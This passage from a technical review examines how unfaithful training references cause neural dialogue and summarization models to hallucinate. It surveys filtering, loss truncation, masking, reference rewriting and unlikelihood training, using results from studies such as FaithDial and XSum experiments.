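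A larger sample again suggests amplification. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, collected labels for 12,288 replies by four models, each trained on all three datasets. Overall, 70.1% of the replies contained unsupported information. The rate for T5 with control tokens was 30.8%, so if each model contributed about equally, the other three (GPT-2, DoHA and plain T5) averaged about 83%. This average is well above any of the human rates in the 2022 audit, though the 2021 annotators did not label human replies for comparison.

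In Wizard of Wikipedia, the linguists classed 50.9% of the human hallucinations as disclosure, meaning opinions, feelings and personal experiences. The share was 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. Most hallucinations from GPT-2 and DoHA were also disclosure, and both models used it more than people did. Part of the measured increase therefore comes from more talk about oneself, which is a different problem from wrong facts about the topic. It is still not harmless, because GPT-2 cannot truthfully claim a career in photography the way a crowdworker can truthfully say that their parents come from Kentucky.

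### What might cause an increase

Dziri and colleagues suggest four causes but did not test any of them:

- During training, a model always continues from words that a person wrote, but in use it continues from its own. An early unsupported phrase could therefore lead to more.
- Maximum-likelihood training makes a model give substantial probability to every reference, including the bad ones.
- The supported reply may be the most probable one, and random sampling may steer the model away from it.
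- Pretraining on internet text may leave a model with habits that fine-tuning does not remove.

The second cause alone would only lead a model to match its references' rate. The third is easier to test. The audit used nucleus sampling, which picks each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.6. The larger 2021 sample used 0.9, which allows less likely words and may have contributed to its high rates.

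*Neural Path Hunter* (2021) compared several ways of choosing words, using GPT-2 on another dialogue dataset. Choosing the most probable word at each step produced the fewest hallucinations, and a form of random sampling produced the most, at 40.33%. This fits the third explanation. The worked example of dates in medical summaries showed the opposite, but in dialogue the most likely words may come from the source more often. The audit used only one sampling setting, so GPT-2's excess could be larger or smaller under another.

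### Rewriting the conversations

If the references cause much of the invention, repairing them should reduce it. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having crowdworkers rewrite part of Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers had to replace unsupported content with information from the snippet, paraphrased rather than copied. If the snippet did not answer a question, they had to acknowledge this in the new reply and offer something relevant. One original wizard, asked about surfing, claimed to love it. In the rewrite, the wizard says it is a bot and can't surf, then describes what surfers do.

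The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They also changed 28.1% of the other speaker's messages, mostly because these no longer made sense after the edits. The resulting dataset, FaithDial, has 5,649 conversations. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in a large audit of the original dataset.

The researchers then trained T5 on the original and the rewritten replies, and three people judged each of 200 outputs per model. They also tested the FaithDial version on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, against T5 models trained on those datasets:

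| Test conversations | Hallucinated replies, T5 trained on unedited data | Hallucinated replies, T5 trained on FaithDial |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 55.8% | 23.2% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 48.4% |
| TopicalChat | 71.4% | 41.0% |

This is much stronger evidence about the role of references than a comparison between datasets, because the model stayed the same and the training conversations had a common origin. FaithDial is also only about a third the size of Wizard of Wikipedia, so the improvement did not come from more data. But besides changing factual support, the rewriting taught the model not to claim a personal life. Since about half of the human hallucinations were personal disclosures, this may account for a good part of the gain.

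On dialogues like those it was trained on, the more faithful model scored higher for engagingness (2.33 versus 1.72 on a scale from 1 to 4) and cooperativeness (3.63 versus 2.97), although judges gave these ratings only to faithful replies. On TopicalChat, it scored lower for both engagingness (2.20 versus 2.56) and cooperativeness (3.07 versus 3.53). Models can also learn to admit that they lack an answer. The best FaithDial-trained model, which had an additional training objective, responded appropriately to 83.2% of 200 questions that could not be answered from the snippet, compared with 33.3% for a T5 model trained on the original replies with the hardest examples ignored.

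The two versions of T5 also suggest that models don't always amplify the hallucination in their training data. The one trained on Wizard of Wikipedia hallucinated less often than the people who wrote its references, at 48.0% against at least 62.0%. The one trained on FaithDial had a hallucination rate of 23.2%, about four times the 5.6% rate in its references. ToTTo's revised references were likewise much more faithful than the outputs of models trained on them. Models most clearly exceed their references' error rate when the references are clean, probably because most of the remaining errors are then the model's own.

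### More recent models

Newer dialogue studies rarely measure people and models side by side. *When Harry Meets Superman* (2025) comes close, though it measures reuse of the source instead of invention. Its models wrote dialogue for characters based on short biographies. Rare words from the biographies appeared at a rate of 5.84% in the human dialogues, 5.18% in those of a fine-tuned model, and 40.69% in those of a model that was given an instruction but not fine-tuned. The fine-tuned model reused the source about as much as people did, which is closer to the XSum result than to GPT-2's.

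*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) trained models to cite their snippets and reports a hallucination rate of 0.0% for two sizes of Flan-T5, as measured by an entailment classifier. However, classifiers can miss many hallucinations in dialogue. In the FaithDial experiment, a classifier trained on the edited replies flagged 4.3% of T5's output, while people found hallucinations in 23.2%. The citations also may not explain the low rate, since a one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.0% in English without grounding its citations in the snippets.

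## Does removing divergent examples stop the invention?

Removing divergent examples from the training data usually reduces the unsupported content a model adds, but doesn't eliminate it. In an experiment on chart summaries, the share of outputs with outside information fell from 38% to 17%. Every filter misses some kinds of divergence. The benefit is also hard to measure, because filtering can make outputs shorter or closer to the wording of the source, and several studies score the outputs with the same tool that selected the training data.

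### Matching names

The simplest filters check whether particular details in the reference also appear in the source. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) used a standard program to find the names of people, places, organizations and events in reference summaries. They deleted any reference sentence containing a name that was not in the article. XSum references have only one sentence, so they had to discard the whole pair when that sentence failed the check. The filter removed 34% of XSum's training pairs, 7% of Newsroom's and almost none of CNN/DM's, where references usually have several sentences.

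On XSum, training BART on the filtered data instead of the original reduced the share of names in its summaries that did not occur in the article from 6.1% to 1.8%, while ROUGE barely changed. One test article described a study of coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands. The model trained on the original data compared them with people in the UK, which the article never mentions, while the model trained on the filtered data named no country.

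Nan and colleagues tested both models only on articles whose references passed the same filter, which excluded a third of XSum's test set. The remaining articles may have been easier, since the journalists had summarized them without adding names that weren't in the text.

Only part of a name has to match, so "Obama" in the article is enough to support "Barack Obama" in the reference. This keeps many sensible references, but an invented "Nigel Goldsmith" would also pass if the article contained "Goldsmith". The filter ignores dates and numbers, because writers express them in too many ways, so it would miss the "2016" in the Goldsmith reference. This leniency is probably much of the reason the filter kept two thirds of XSum, while the entity test in the experiment by Cao and colleagues would keep only about a quarter. The filter also misses false statements about people and places that the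 article does name.

### Correcting the source instead of the text

When the source is a list of attributes, a program can check each fact separately. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, did this for E2E, whose restaurant descriptions cover up to eight attributes, such as price range and area. They wrote search patterns for the attributes and ran them on every description. Where a description and its data disagreed, they changed the data. For example, the data for a coffee shop called Cotto included a price and a riverside location, but the crowdworker's description put it in the city centre and left out the price. They changed the location in the data to the city centre and removed the price.

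This approach keeps descriptions that a filter would discard. The training set still shrank by 20%, because Dušek and colleagues removed examples that overlapped with the test set. The patterns were imperfect, with at least one error in 39 of 200 corrected examples. Even so, errors by TGen, a standard model for the task, fell from 4.27% of facts to 0.12% on the original test set. Errors by another model, SC-LSTM, fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%, so most of them must have had another cause.

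Most of TGen's errors were omissions, however. To find out which kind of cleaning mattered, Dušek and colleagues also corrected only the omissions or only the additions. These are TGen's error rates on the corrected test set:

| Training data | All errors | Omitted facts | Added facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.05% | 3.59% | 0.40% |
| Only additions corrected | 3.29% | 3.23% | 0.05% |
| Only omissions corrected | 1.86% | 1.40% | 0.37% |
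| Both corrected | 0.87% | 0.72% | 0.07% |

Correcting omissions had the larger effect on total errors, as Dušek and colleagues stress, but the rate of added facts hardly changed until they corrected the additions, when it fell by more than 80%. One would expect this if models learn to add facts by training on references that do so. The rates are very low, though, and a manual check of 100 outputs from each version of TGen on the original test set found no added facts. The patterns also cover only the eight attributes, so they would miss an invented garden or live band.

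### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier can catch additions that involve no new name or number. Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, cite the headline "Three foreign boxers join British stable". The source sentence reports that a British promoter has signed three title contenders, but nothing in it shows that they are foreign.

Matsumaru and colleagues first had three people judge whether articles supported their headlines, using 1,000 headlines from Gigaword and 1,000 from JAMUL, a Japanese dataset. The first sentence of the article supported 70.3% of the Gigaword headlines, and the full article supported 92.8%. In JAMUL, the first three sentences supported 61.4%, and the full article supported 94.2%. Most of the divergence therefore came from cutting the articles short, and restoring the full text would have removed it. They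 filtered the data instead, because training on long sources takes more computation and their Japanese training data contained only the first three sentences of each article.

Matsumaru and colleagues' classifiers were 91.7% accurate on Gigaword and 83.9% on the Japanese data. At that accuracy, the Gigaword classifier would misjudge roughly 300,000 of the 3.8 million training pairs. Filtering left 71% of the Gigaword pairs and 49% of the Japanese pairs. To restore the original number of pairs, they generated new headlines for the discarded articles.

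One person then judged 109 headlines from each model. The share that were truthful rose from 77.1% to 85.3% on Gigaword and from 89.9% to 92.7% on JAMUL. With samples this small, both gains could be due to chance. One Gigaword example was about a shooting in southern Egypt. The original model placed it in Kashmir, while the new model gave no location.

Chart summaries provide stronger evidence from human judges. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used a classifier to compare each sentence of a reference with the chart's title and data, and deleted the sentences that scored too low. The classifier was built for prose rather than lists of numbers, and it filtered 31 of 100 summaries incorrectly. The researchers trained T5 on the original and the filtered references, and five people judged each of 50 outputs per model. With filtering, outside information fell from 38% to 17%, and the share of outputs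 with correct values rose from 56% to 76%. But 28% of the outputs from the model trained on filtered references were only one sentence long, which left less room for either kind of error.

The same researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, inserting sentences generated by GPT-2 into a dataset of chart descriptions that had no unsupported content. T5 hallucinated in none of 50 outputs when trained on the original descriptions and in 27 when trained on the altered ones. The inserted sentences were probably cruder than anything a person would add, and they made most of the outputs repetitive. Still, the experiment shows that adding unsupported text to clean references can cause a model to hallucinate.

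Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, applied an entailment filter to XL-Sum, a dataset of BBC articles in 45 languages built much like XSum. Their classifier accepted 60% of the English references and 28% of the Punjabi ones. It accepted fewer than half in 38 of the languages. Some of these rejections may be mistakes, because the classifier had training examples in only 15 languages. Filtering can also leave very little data for a small language. Scottish Gaelic went from 1,313 training pairs to 557. Aharoni and colleagues still report gains over strong baselines in both automatic and human evaluation.

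### Scores from language models

Other filters score the references and keep the highest-scoring ones. BARTScore, for example, is based on the probability BART assigns to a summary given the article. Such a score can be high for an unsupported detail that is easy for BART to predict. Developers can also use large language models as judges by asking them to rate a summary or list its errors.

In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) compared several scores on scientific papers. They built PMC-Large, which pairs 1.88 million biomedical articles with their authors' abstracts as references. Earlier medical research had found inconsistent numbers or overstated conclusions in some abstracts, though abstracts seem safer than news headlines because they summarize the whole article.

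They scored 10,000 of the abstracts with four metrics. AlignScore and SummaC use models trained to judge whether a source supports a text. G-Eval and FineSurE use a large language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash. G-Eval rates coherence and relevance as well as factual consistency, while FineSurE checks each sentence for errors. FineSurE returned usable results for only 5,775 abstracts.

The metrics agreed only weakly on which abstracts were good. The highest correlation, 0.52, was between G-Eval and FineSurE, and may be partly due to their shared judge. AlignScore's correlation was 0.23 with G-Eval and 0.29 with FineSurE. SummaC's correlations with the others were close to zero. The choice of metric therefore largely determines which references a filter removes. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) handles such conflicts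 by dropping the pairs of summaries that its metrics rank differently, which were 27% to 37% of all pairs.

### Better data, or just less of it?

A filtered dataset is smaller than the original, and size alone can change how often a model invents. Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, tested for this with random subsets. They scored the references in CNN/DM, XSum and the English part of XL-Sum with three metrics:

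- BERTScore compares the words of the summary with the most similar words in the article.
- BARTScore measures the summary's probability given the article.
- DAE (Dependency Arc Entailment) checks each grammatical link between words in the summary.

They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter by each metric, which left between 53% and 58% of the pairs. Then they trained BART separately on the full data, the filtered data and a random sample the same size as the filtered data.

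On XSum, the random selection did almost as well as the filtered data on two of the metrics. BARTScore, where values closer to zero are better, was −2.452 for the model trained on all the data, −2.386 for the random selection and −2.383 for the filtered data. BERTScore was similar. Filtering was clearly better only on DAE, where it scored 0.447, compared with 0.413 for the random selection and 0.420 for the full data. DAE is also the most relevant of the three here, because it was the best at detecting content that cannot be verified from the article.

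Guo and colleagues take the random selection's good results as further evidence that too much faulty data is harmful. But a random selection contains the same proportion of faulty references as the full dataset. Shorter training is a more likely explanation, since Goyal and colleagues found that factual errors became more common as training on XSum went on. Similarly, when Aharoni and colleagues trained on all the XL-Sum data, the summaries were best supported by the articles after 3,600 training steps, while ROUGE did not peak until 15,000. Studies such as the one by Nan and colleagues don't compare the filtered data with a random selection of the same size, so the improvement they attribute to filtering may come from shorter training.

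Paraskevopoulou and colleagues included such comparisons. From 100,000 pairs, they chose the abstracts with the highest AlignScore and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on them. These are its scores on 500 test articles:

| Training data | AlignScore | SummaC | G-Eval | FineSurE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random pairs | 0.825 | 0.392 | 0.843 | 0.913 |
| 5,000 pairs with the highest AlignScore | 0.883 | 0.398 | 0.849 | 0.957 |
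| All 100,000 pairs | 0.828 | 0.391 | 0.874 | 0.935 |

The selected pairs beat the random ones on every metric and beat the full data on all but G-Eval. Using less data does not explain the advantage here, because random selections tended to score slightly better as they grew, up to 10,000 pairs.

The filtering studies differ a lot in what they control for:

| Study | Data left after filtering | Comparison at equal size | Human judgement of outputs |
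|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues | 66% of XSum pairs | None | None |
| Dušek and colleagues | Same descriptions with corrected data, minus test overlaps | None | 100 outputs per version |
| Matsumaru and colleagues | 71% and 49% of pairs | Generated headlines restored the original size | One judge, 109 outputs per model |
| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | References with some sentences deleted | None | Five judges per output, 50 outputs per model |
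| Aharoni and colleagues | 41% of pairs in the average language | Random selection, and the references most similar to their articles | Yes, in all 45 languages |
| Guo and colleagues | 53% to 58% of pairs | Random selection | None |
| Paraskevopoulou and colleagues | 1% to 20% of candidate pairs | Random selection | None |

### Fewer inventions, or more copying?

A model that copies from its source rarely invents anything. *FEQA* (2020) reports that models make more factual errors as their sentences depart further from the source's wording. A filter could therefore improve faithfulness simply by favouring references that copy from the source.

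Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how much copying alone can achieve. They sorted Gigaword's training pairs into quarters by the share of the headline's words that also occur in the source, and trained a separate BART model on each quarter. Three people then judged each model's headlines for the same 200 articles:

| Training headlines | Output words found in the source | Judgements of "faithful" |
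|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All the data | 76.1% | 83.3% |

On WikiHow, a dataset of how-to instructions, faithfulness rose from 67.8% with the quarter of training examples that copied least from their sources to 91.1% with the quarter that copied most. On Gigaword, the quarters were similar in size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference there. Selecting examples for copying, without checking whether the source supports the headline, raised faithfulness as much as some faithfulness filters do.

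Copying and support are hard to separate, however, because an added fact usually adds new words. The headlines that copy least probably also contain the most unsupported content, so selecting headlines by how much they copy is itself a crude filter for divergence. Still, copying may not fully explain faithfulness. The model trained on the third quarter copied a little less than the model trained on all the data, yet judges considered it more faithful, though the gap is small for 200 articles.

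Ladhak and colleagues propose comparing each method with a model that copies equally often. On Gigaword, loss truncation, which ignores the training examples with the highest loss, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%. But it also increased copying, and a model that copied equally often would have scored slightly higher, judging by the results for the quarters. The filtering studies did not make this comparison directly. Aharoni and colleagues came closest by training a model on the same number of references, chosen for their similarity to the article. In Matsumaru and colleagues' experiment, the share of words taken from the source rose from 75.4% to 79.9% on Gigaword, so copying may account for some of the improvement in truthfulness.

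Faithful summaries don't have to copy this much. For each article, Ladhak and colleagues took the four quarter models' headlines, kept those that human judges had rated most faithful, and picked the one that copied least. The chosen headlines were 98.0% faithful, and only 63.6% of their words came from the source. Without those judgements, an automatic selector reached only 84.2% faithfulness at a similar level of copying. The models could often produce a headline that was both faithful and reworded, but it was difficult to identify automatically.

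### Scores that penalize or flatter a filter

ROUGE can make a useful filter look harmful, because a model loses points for leaving out unsupported details that the test references contain. On the larger of the two chart datasets, filtering lowered ROUGE from 55.0 to 50.7. Nan et al. and Guo et al. avoided this problem by filtering the test references too, but their ROUGE scores cover only some of the articles.

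Output length can also distort comparisons. When a filter deletes more sentences or claims from the training data, the model learns to write shorter outputs, which leave less room for errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which filters instruction data, therefore controls for length.

Scoring outputs with the metric that selected the training data makes a filter look better, whereas ROUGE makes it look worse. A model trained on the selected data learns to produce whatever the metric rewards, including errors that the metric misses. Guo and colleagues took all three of their factual-consistency scores from the metrics they had filtered with, and they acknowledge the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. Matsumaru and colleagues found that the share of Gigaword headlines accepted by their classifier rose from 85.8% to 93.6%, but the same classifier had chosen the training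 pairs.

The results on PMC-Large are less circular, because Paraskevopoulou and colleagues also used metrics that played no part in selecting the data. At every training-set size they tried, choosing abstracts by AlignScore also raised FineSurE. With 1,000 training pairs, for example, FineSurE rose from 0.906 to 0.949. G-Eval fell from 0.838 to 0.824, perhaps because it also rates coherence and relevance. The gain in FineSurE suggests a real improvement in faithfulness, but they did not measure how much the models copied or have human judges check the summaries.

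## Can divergent examples be repaired or down-weighted instead of discarded?

Divergent examples can be repaired or down-weighted, and repair seems to work better. In one study of hospital notes, rewriting the unsupported sentences in the references cut the share of unsupported medical terms in a model's summaries from 36.8% to 3.8%, while a common form of down-weighting lowered it only to 36.3%. Down-weighting takes much less effort, because it relies on the model's own loss and nobody has to decide which references are at fault. It has also done better on some other datasets.

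### Ignoring the references with the highest loss

The best-known way to down-weight bad references is *loss truncation*, which Kang and Hashimoto introduced. After some ordinary training, it ignores the references to which the model gives the lowest probability. Log loss punishes a model without limit for ruling out a bad reference, so they suggest judging models by *total variation distance* instead. Imagine a judge who sees a source and one text, equally likely to come from a person or the model, and has to decide which. If the best possible judge is wrong with probability e, then

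total variation distance = 1 − 2e

The distance is 0 if the judge can only guess and 1 if the judge is always right. A small share of bad references can therefore change the distance only slightly.

The earlier example of dates in medical summaries shows why this matters. There, 60% of the references gave one of 120 equally likely months, and log loss was lowest when the model gave a date with the same probability, q = 0.6. Now suppose that the summaries are otherwise identical and that the judge knows what each reference says. The distance is then

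0.6 × (1 − q ÷ 120) + 0.4 × q = 0.6 + 0.395q

This is lowest at q = 0, so the best model never gives a date. An invented date is nearly always wrong, which reveals that a model wrote the text.

Total variation distance is hard to minimize directly, so Kang and Hashimoto use log loss on part of the data as a substitute. If training ignores a fraction c of the references, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the remaining references and the model, then

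(total variation distance)² ≤ D ÷ 2 + 2c + c²

Suppose a model reproduces 90% of the references perfectly and gives the other 10% zero probability. The true distance is 0.1. With c = 0, D is infinite and the formula gives no useful upper limit on the distance. With c = 0.1, D is zero and the upper limit is about 0.46.

The formula holds whichever references the training ignores. Kang and Hashimoto chose those with the highest loss because, in their Gigaword sample, more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 required new facts. The method has three steps:

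1. Train on all the data for a while. Losses are uninformative at first, and even a faulty reference can teach a model to write fluently.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the value that separates the highest fraction c from the rest.
3. Continue training, but set the loss of any example above that value to zero, so that it has no effect on the model.

On Gigaword they used c = 0.6, but the formula guarantees nothing once c exceeds about 0.41, because total variation distance can never exceed 1. Only 35% of the headlines in their sample required new facts, so the method must also have ignored many sound ones.

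Crowdworkers rated the resulting headlines 3.79 on average for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model using beam search and 3.63 for the references. But the truncated model had another advantage, because it generated many headlines for each article and the researchers picked one at random from the most probable tenth. The ratings don't show how much of the gain came from this selection. Without it, truncation still raised a separate score for overall quality from 0.58 to 0.70.

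### Do unsupported references have a higher loss?

Flores and Cohan tested this assumption on five datasets and found that it held only weakly. Before fine-tuning, the average loss on Cochrane was 8.44 for references with an unsupported name, date, number or medical condition and 9.08 for the others, the reverse of the pattern loss truncation relies on. On CNN/DM and XSum, the two averages were almost identical. After one pass through the data, unsupported references had the higher average loss on all five datasets (0.65 versus 0.44 on Cochrane, and 0.049 versus 0.043 on XSum), but the two groups still overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them cleanly.

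This is because most words in a reference are not names or dates. In the worked example, only the date varied, so the dated references stood out. In a real summary, the loss on all the other words obscures the difference.

Flores and Cohan therefore tried an entity-level version, which still ignores whole references but chooses them by the loss on names, dates and similar items alone. They also tried deleting unsupported sentences or whole examples before training. The table gives the share of outputs with at least one unsupported item, with ROUGE in brackets:

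| Training | Cochrane | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 69.3% (44.7) | 68.1% (29.9) | 76.9% (35.2) |
| Loss truncation | 42.7% (37.6) | 58.8% (29.0) | 72.6% (36.4) |
| Entity-level truncation | 20.6% (21.8) | 61.3% (29.7) | 75.5% (34.5) |
| Unsupported sentences deleted | 42.1% (33.7) | 32.0% (34.5) | 70.0% (34.9) |
| Whole examples deleted | 37.1% (31.9) | 66.7% (30.4) | 69.3% (34.8) |

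The 20.6% on Cochrane is less impressive than it looks, because ROUGE fell by half. Leaving out invented dates can't explain such a large drop, so the model probably left out a lot of supported content too. An automatic measure of faithfulness based on question answering also fell, from 0.543 to 0.431.

On CNN/DM, deleting sentences from the references more than halved the rate, while deleting whole examples hardly changed it. This is odd because both methods used the same test for unsupported items. Deleting sentences also shortens the references, which may explain part of the drop. The test seems to have missed many unsupported items, since filtering with it removed only 35% of the training pairs, while Flores and Cohan's check had flagged 74% of a sample of test references.

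The small gain on XSum, from 76.9% to 69.3%, is weak evidence of what cleaning can achieve. The starting model had already been trained on unfiltered XSum, so one pass through cleaner data had to correct errors it had learned instead of preventing them. Nan and colleagues got a much larger relative drop in unsupported names when they filtered XSum.

### Ignoring only the unsupported words

Ignoring a whole reference because of one unsupported date also discards the supported content. Goyal and colleagues instead applied truncation to individual words. They trained BART on XSum normally for 5,000 steps, then ignored the half of the words with the highest loss for another 5,000. The resulting summaries had fewer factual errors than the ordinary model's, according to an automatic classifier, while ROUGE and the amount of copying stayed about the same. Ignoring the half of the *summaries* with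 the highest loss brought no improvement. Goyal and colleagues suggest that three or four unsupported words in a 20-word summary affect its average loss too little to identify it.

A word that is hard to predict has high loss even if the source supports it. In the reference about the rugby player Jack Lam, for example, the method at some points ignored "Bristol" and "club" along with the unsupported details, even though both words are in the article.

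Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, used a trained detector to find the unsupported words. They trained it on 2,000 of the summaries in which annotators had marked unsupported words for the 2020 study of XSum. Summarization training then maximizes the sum, over the words of each reference, of

M × log P(next word | source, words so far)

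where M is 0 if the detector marks the next word as unsupported and 1 otherwise. In the Goldsmith reference, training would no longer make "2016" more likely, but the model would still see "2016" when learning to predict "London".

The detector was far from perfect. It caught 84% of the words that annotators had marked, but only 62% of the words it flagged were among them. Masking these words still helped:

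| Training on XSum | Summaries with an error, according to the detector | Human judgements of "factual" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 70.9% | 39.1% |
| Unsupported words masked | 61.4% | 46.5% |

The human judgements are stronger evidence here than the detector's results, because the detector had also guided the training. Seven people judged each summary, but the sample covered only 50 articles. All three models started from a BART model already trained on XSum, so these results may understate the benefit too.

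### Rewriting the references

Masking stops a model from learning an unsupported word but doesn't supply a replacement. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) rewrote the unsupported sentences instead. Their references were doctors' accounts of hospital stays, and their sources were the notes written before each patient left. Only 60% of the medical terms in the references appeared in the notes. Fewer than 2,000 of about 45,000 references had no unsupported terms, so a strict filter would have removed nearly all of them.

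"Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization" trains a model to rewrite reference sentences that the clinical notes don't support. There were no examples of good revisions to learn from, so the paper creates training data by corrupting the 41% of reference sentences that the notes seemed to support. One model corrupts these sentences by swapping medical terms and replacing deleted phrases. A second model, the reviser, learns to restore each original sentence from the corrupted version and up to about five relevant sentences from the notes. The reviser then produces ten versions of each unsupported sentence, with different amounts of copying, and an automatic score selects one.

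One original sentence reports that a patient received Robitussin, with and without codeine, for her cough, but the notes mention the cough and neither medicine. The revised sentence reads "When she arrived on the floor, she was on BiPAP and had a cough." The notes also mention BiPAP, a form of breathing support.

Adams and colleagues then trained the same summarization model on different versions of the data:

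| Training references | Medical terms in the output without support | Output sentences that follow from the notes | Supported reference terms included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Original, with loss truncation | 36.3% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Original, with unsupported terms masked | 33.8% | 55.0% | 47.7% |
| Only well-supported references | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced with sentences from the notes | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
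| Unsupported sentences rewritten | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |

Masking helped little here, perhaps because the model still trained on the rest of the sentence. A model that learns to write "was given" still has to name a medicine. Loss truncation did even worse. Almost every reference contained unsupported content, so there were few clean ones to keep, and the model may not have unlearned what it learned in the first stage of training.

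Copying sentences from the notes achieved most of the improvement, so much of the benefit may come from teaching the model to stay close to its source. Rewriting did better than copying on all three measures. The measure of unsupported terms somewhat favours both methods, because they used the same test to choose which sentences to change. The methods rank the same in the second column, which comes from a separate entailment classifier.

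A clinician also rated ten summaries from each of three models on a scale from 1 to 5. Consistency with the notes was 1.5 for the model trained on the original references, 3.2 for the one trained on the filtered references and 3.5 for the one trained on a version of the rewritten references that copied less. Coherence fell from 3.5 with the original references to 2.7 with the rewritten ones, probably because the reviser handled each sentence separately and lost the usual order in which doctors present a case. With only ten cases, the difference in consistency between filtering and rewriting could easily be chance.

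### Correcting a hundred references by hand

People can also correct the references, as the crowdworkers did for FaithDial. Large language models may need far fewer corrected examples than older models did. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) corrected just 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital. Two medical students compared each summary with its source, a short section of the hospital record, and found 286 facts in total that were unsupported by the source or conflicted with it. Most were probably not mistakes, since the doctors knew things that the section left out. The researchers removed or replaced all of them.

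One study compared versions of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on either original or corrected patient summaries. On 20 new cases, training on the corrected summaries reduced the average number of unfaithful statements from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. The length and the number of missing key facts hardly changed, so the model did not improve by saying less. However, its use of medical jargon rose from 1.05 to 1.68 terms per summary. In one case, the model trained on the original summaries, but not the one trained on the corrected summaries, told a patient to increase a diabetes medicine to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose with no basis in the source.

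GPT-4 was given five example summaries in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned. It averaged 0.70 faults with the original examples, 0.40 with corrected ones and 0.45 with no examples. The corrected examples were therefore only slightly better than none, and the original ones may have done harm. The totals were only 14, 8 and 9 faults, so the differences could be due to chance.

Correcting references this way is slow. Marking the 100 summaries took each student about 36 hours, including time to settle disagreements. GPT-4 was a poor replacement for the students. With the best prompt, it found only 21% of the faults they had marked in the doctors' summaries, and only 20% of the passages it flagged were real faults.

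### Training against marked errors

Masking makes training neutral towards an unsupported phrase, but training can also make the phrase less likely. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of doing this. Instead of using human references, the researchers had four language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters summarize news articles and chat conversations. GPT-4o then marked the unfaithful passages, which it found in 43% of the 111,897 summaries.

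All three methods train as usual on the summaries without marked passages, but differ in how they use the summaries that have them. A weight ε controls how much the unfaithful summaries count.

- **Gradient ascent** reverses the usual training on marked words. For a word with probability p, it adds ε log p to the loss, so the loss falls as p falls.
- **Unlikelihood training** adds −ε log(1 − p) instead, which also falls as p falls but approaches zero.
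- **Task vector negation** fine-tunes two copies of the model, one on faithful summaries and one on unfaithful ones. It adds (1 − ε) times the first copy's changes to the original model's weights and subtracts ε times the second copy's changes.

Gradient ascent and unlikelihood training behave very differently once a word has become improbable. Both lower the score that the model gives a marked word before converting scores to probabilities. If the word's probability is p, the strength of this push is proportional to 1 − p in gradient ascent and to p in unlikelihood training. When p is 0.01, gradient ascent still pushes at 99% of full strength, and unlikelihood training at only 1%. This probably explains why gradient ascent worked only with an ε of 0.01, and why larger values could leave the model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training gave steady improvements even with an ε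 of 0.7.

The baseline model trained only on the summaries without marked passages, as it would after filtering. The comparison therefore shows what the bad examples add when training uses them instead of discarding them. These are the results on XSum articles for the largest and smallest models, with G-Eval on a scale from 1 to 5 and AlignScore from 0 to 1:

| Training | 8 billion parameters: G-Eval | AlignScore | 1 billion parameters: G-Eval | AlignScore |
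|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.585 | 0.906 | 3.875 | 0.855 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.632 | 0.909 | 3.838 | 0.858 |
| Unlikelihood training | 4.702 | 0.919 | 4.100 | 0.895 |
| Task vector negation | 4.686 | 0.935 | 3.741 | 0.841 |

Unlikelihood training was the most reliable method, beating the baseline on both measures for every model and dataset. Task vector negation sometimes did better with the larger models, but it lowered the smallest model's G-Eval score on all three datasets. Huang and colleagues conclude that all three methods improve faithfulness, which overstates the results for gradient ascent and task vector negation on small models.

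Unlikelihood training can also target intrinsic errors, which cleaner references may not prevent. In one conversation, Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons, and he asks her to text him the shop's address. In the baseline model's summary, Robert provides the address. After unlikelihood training, the model correctly writes that he asks for it.

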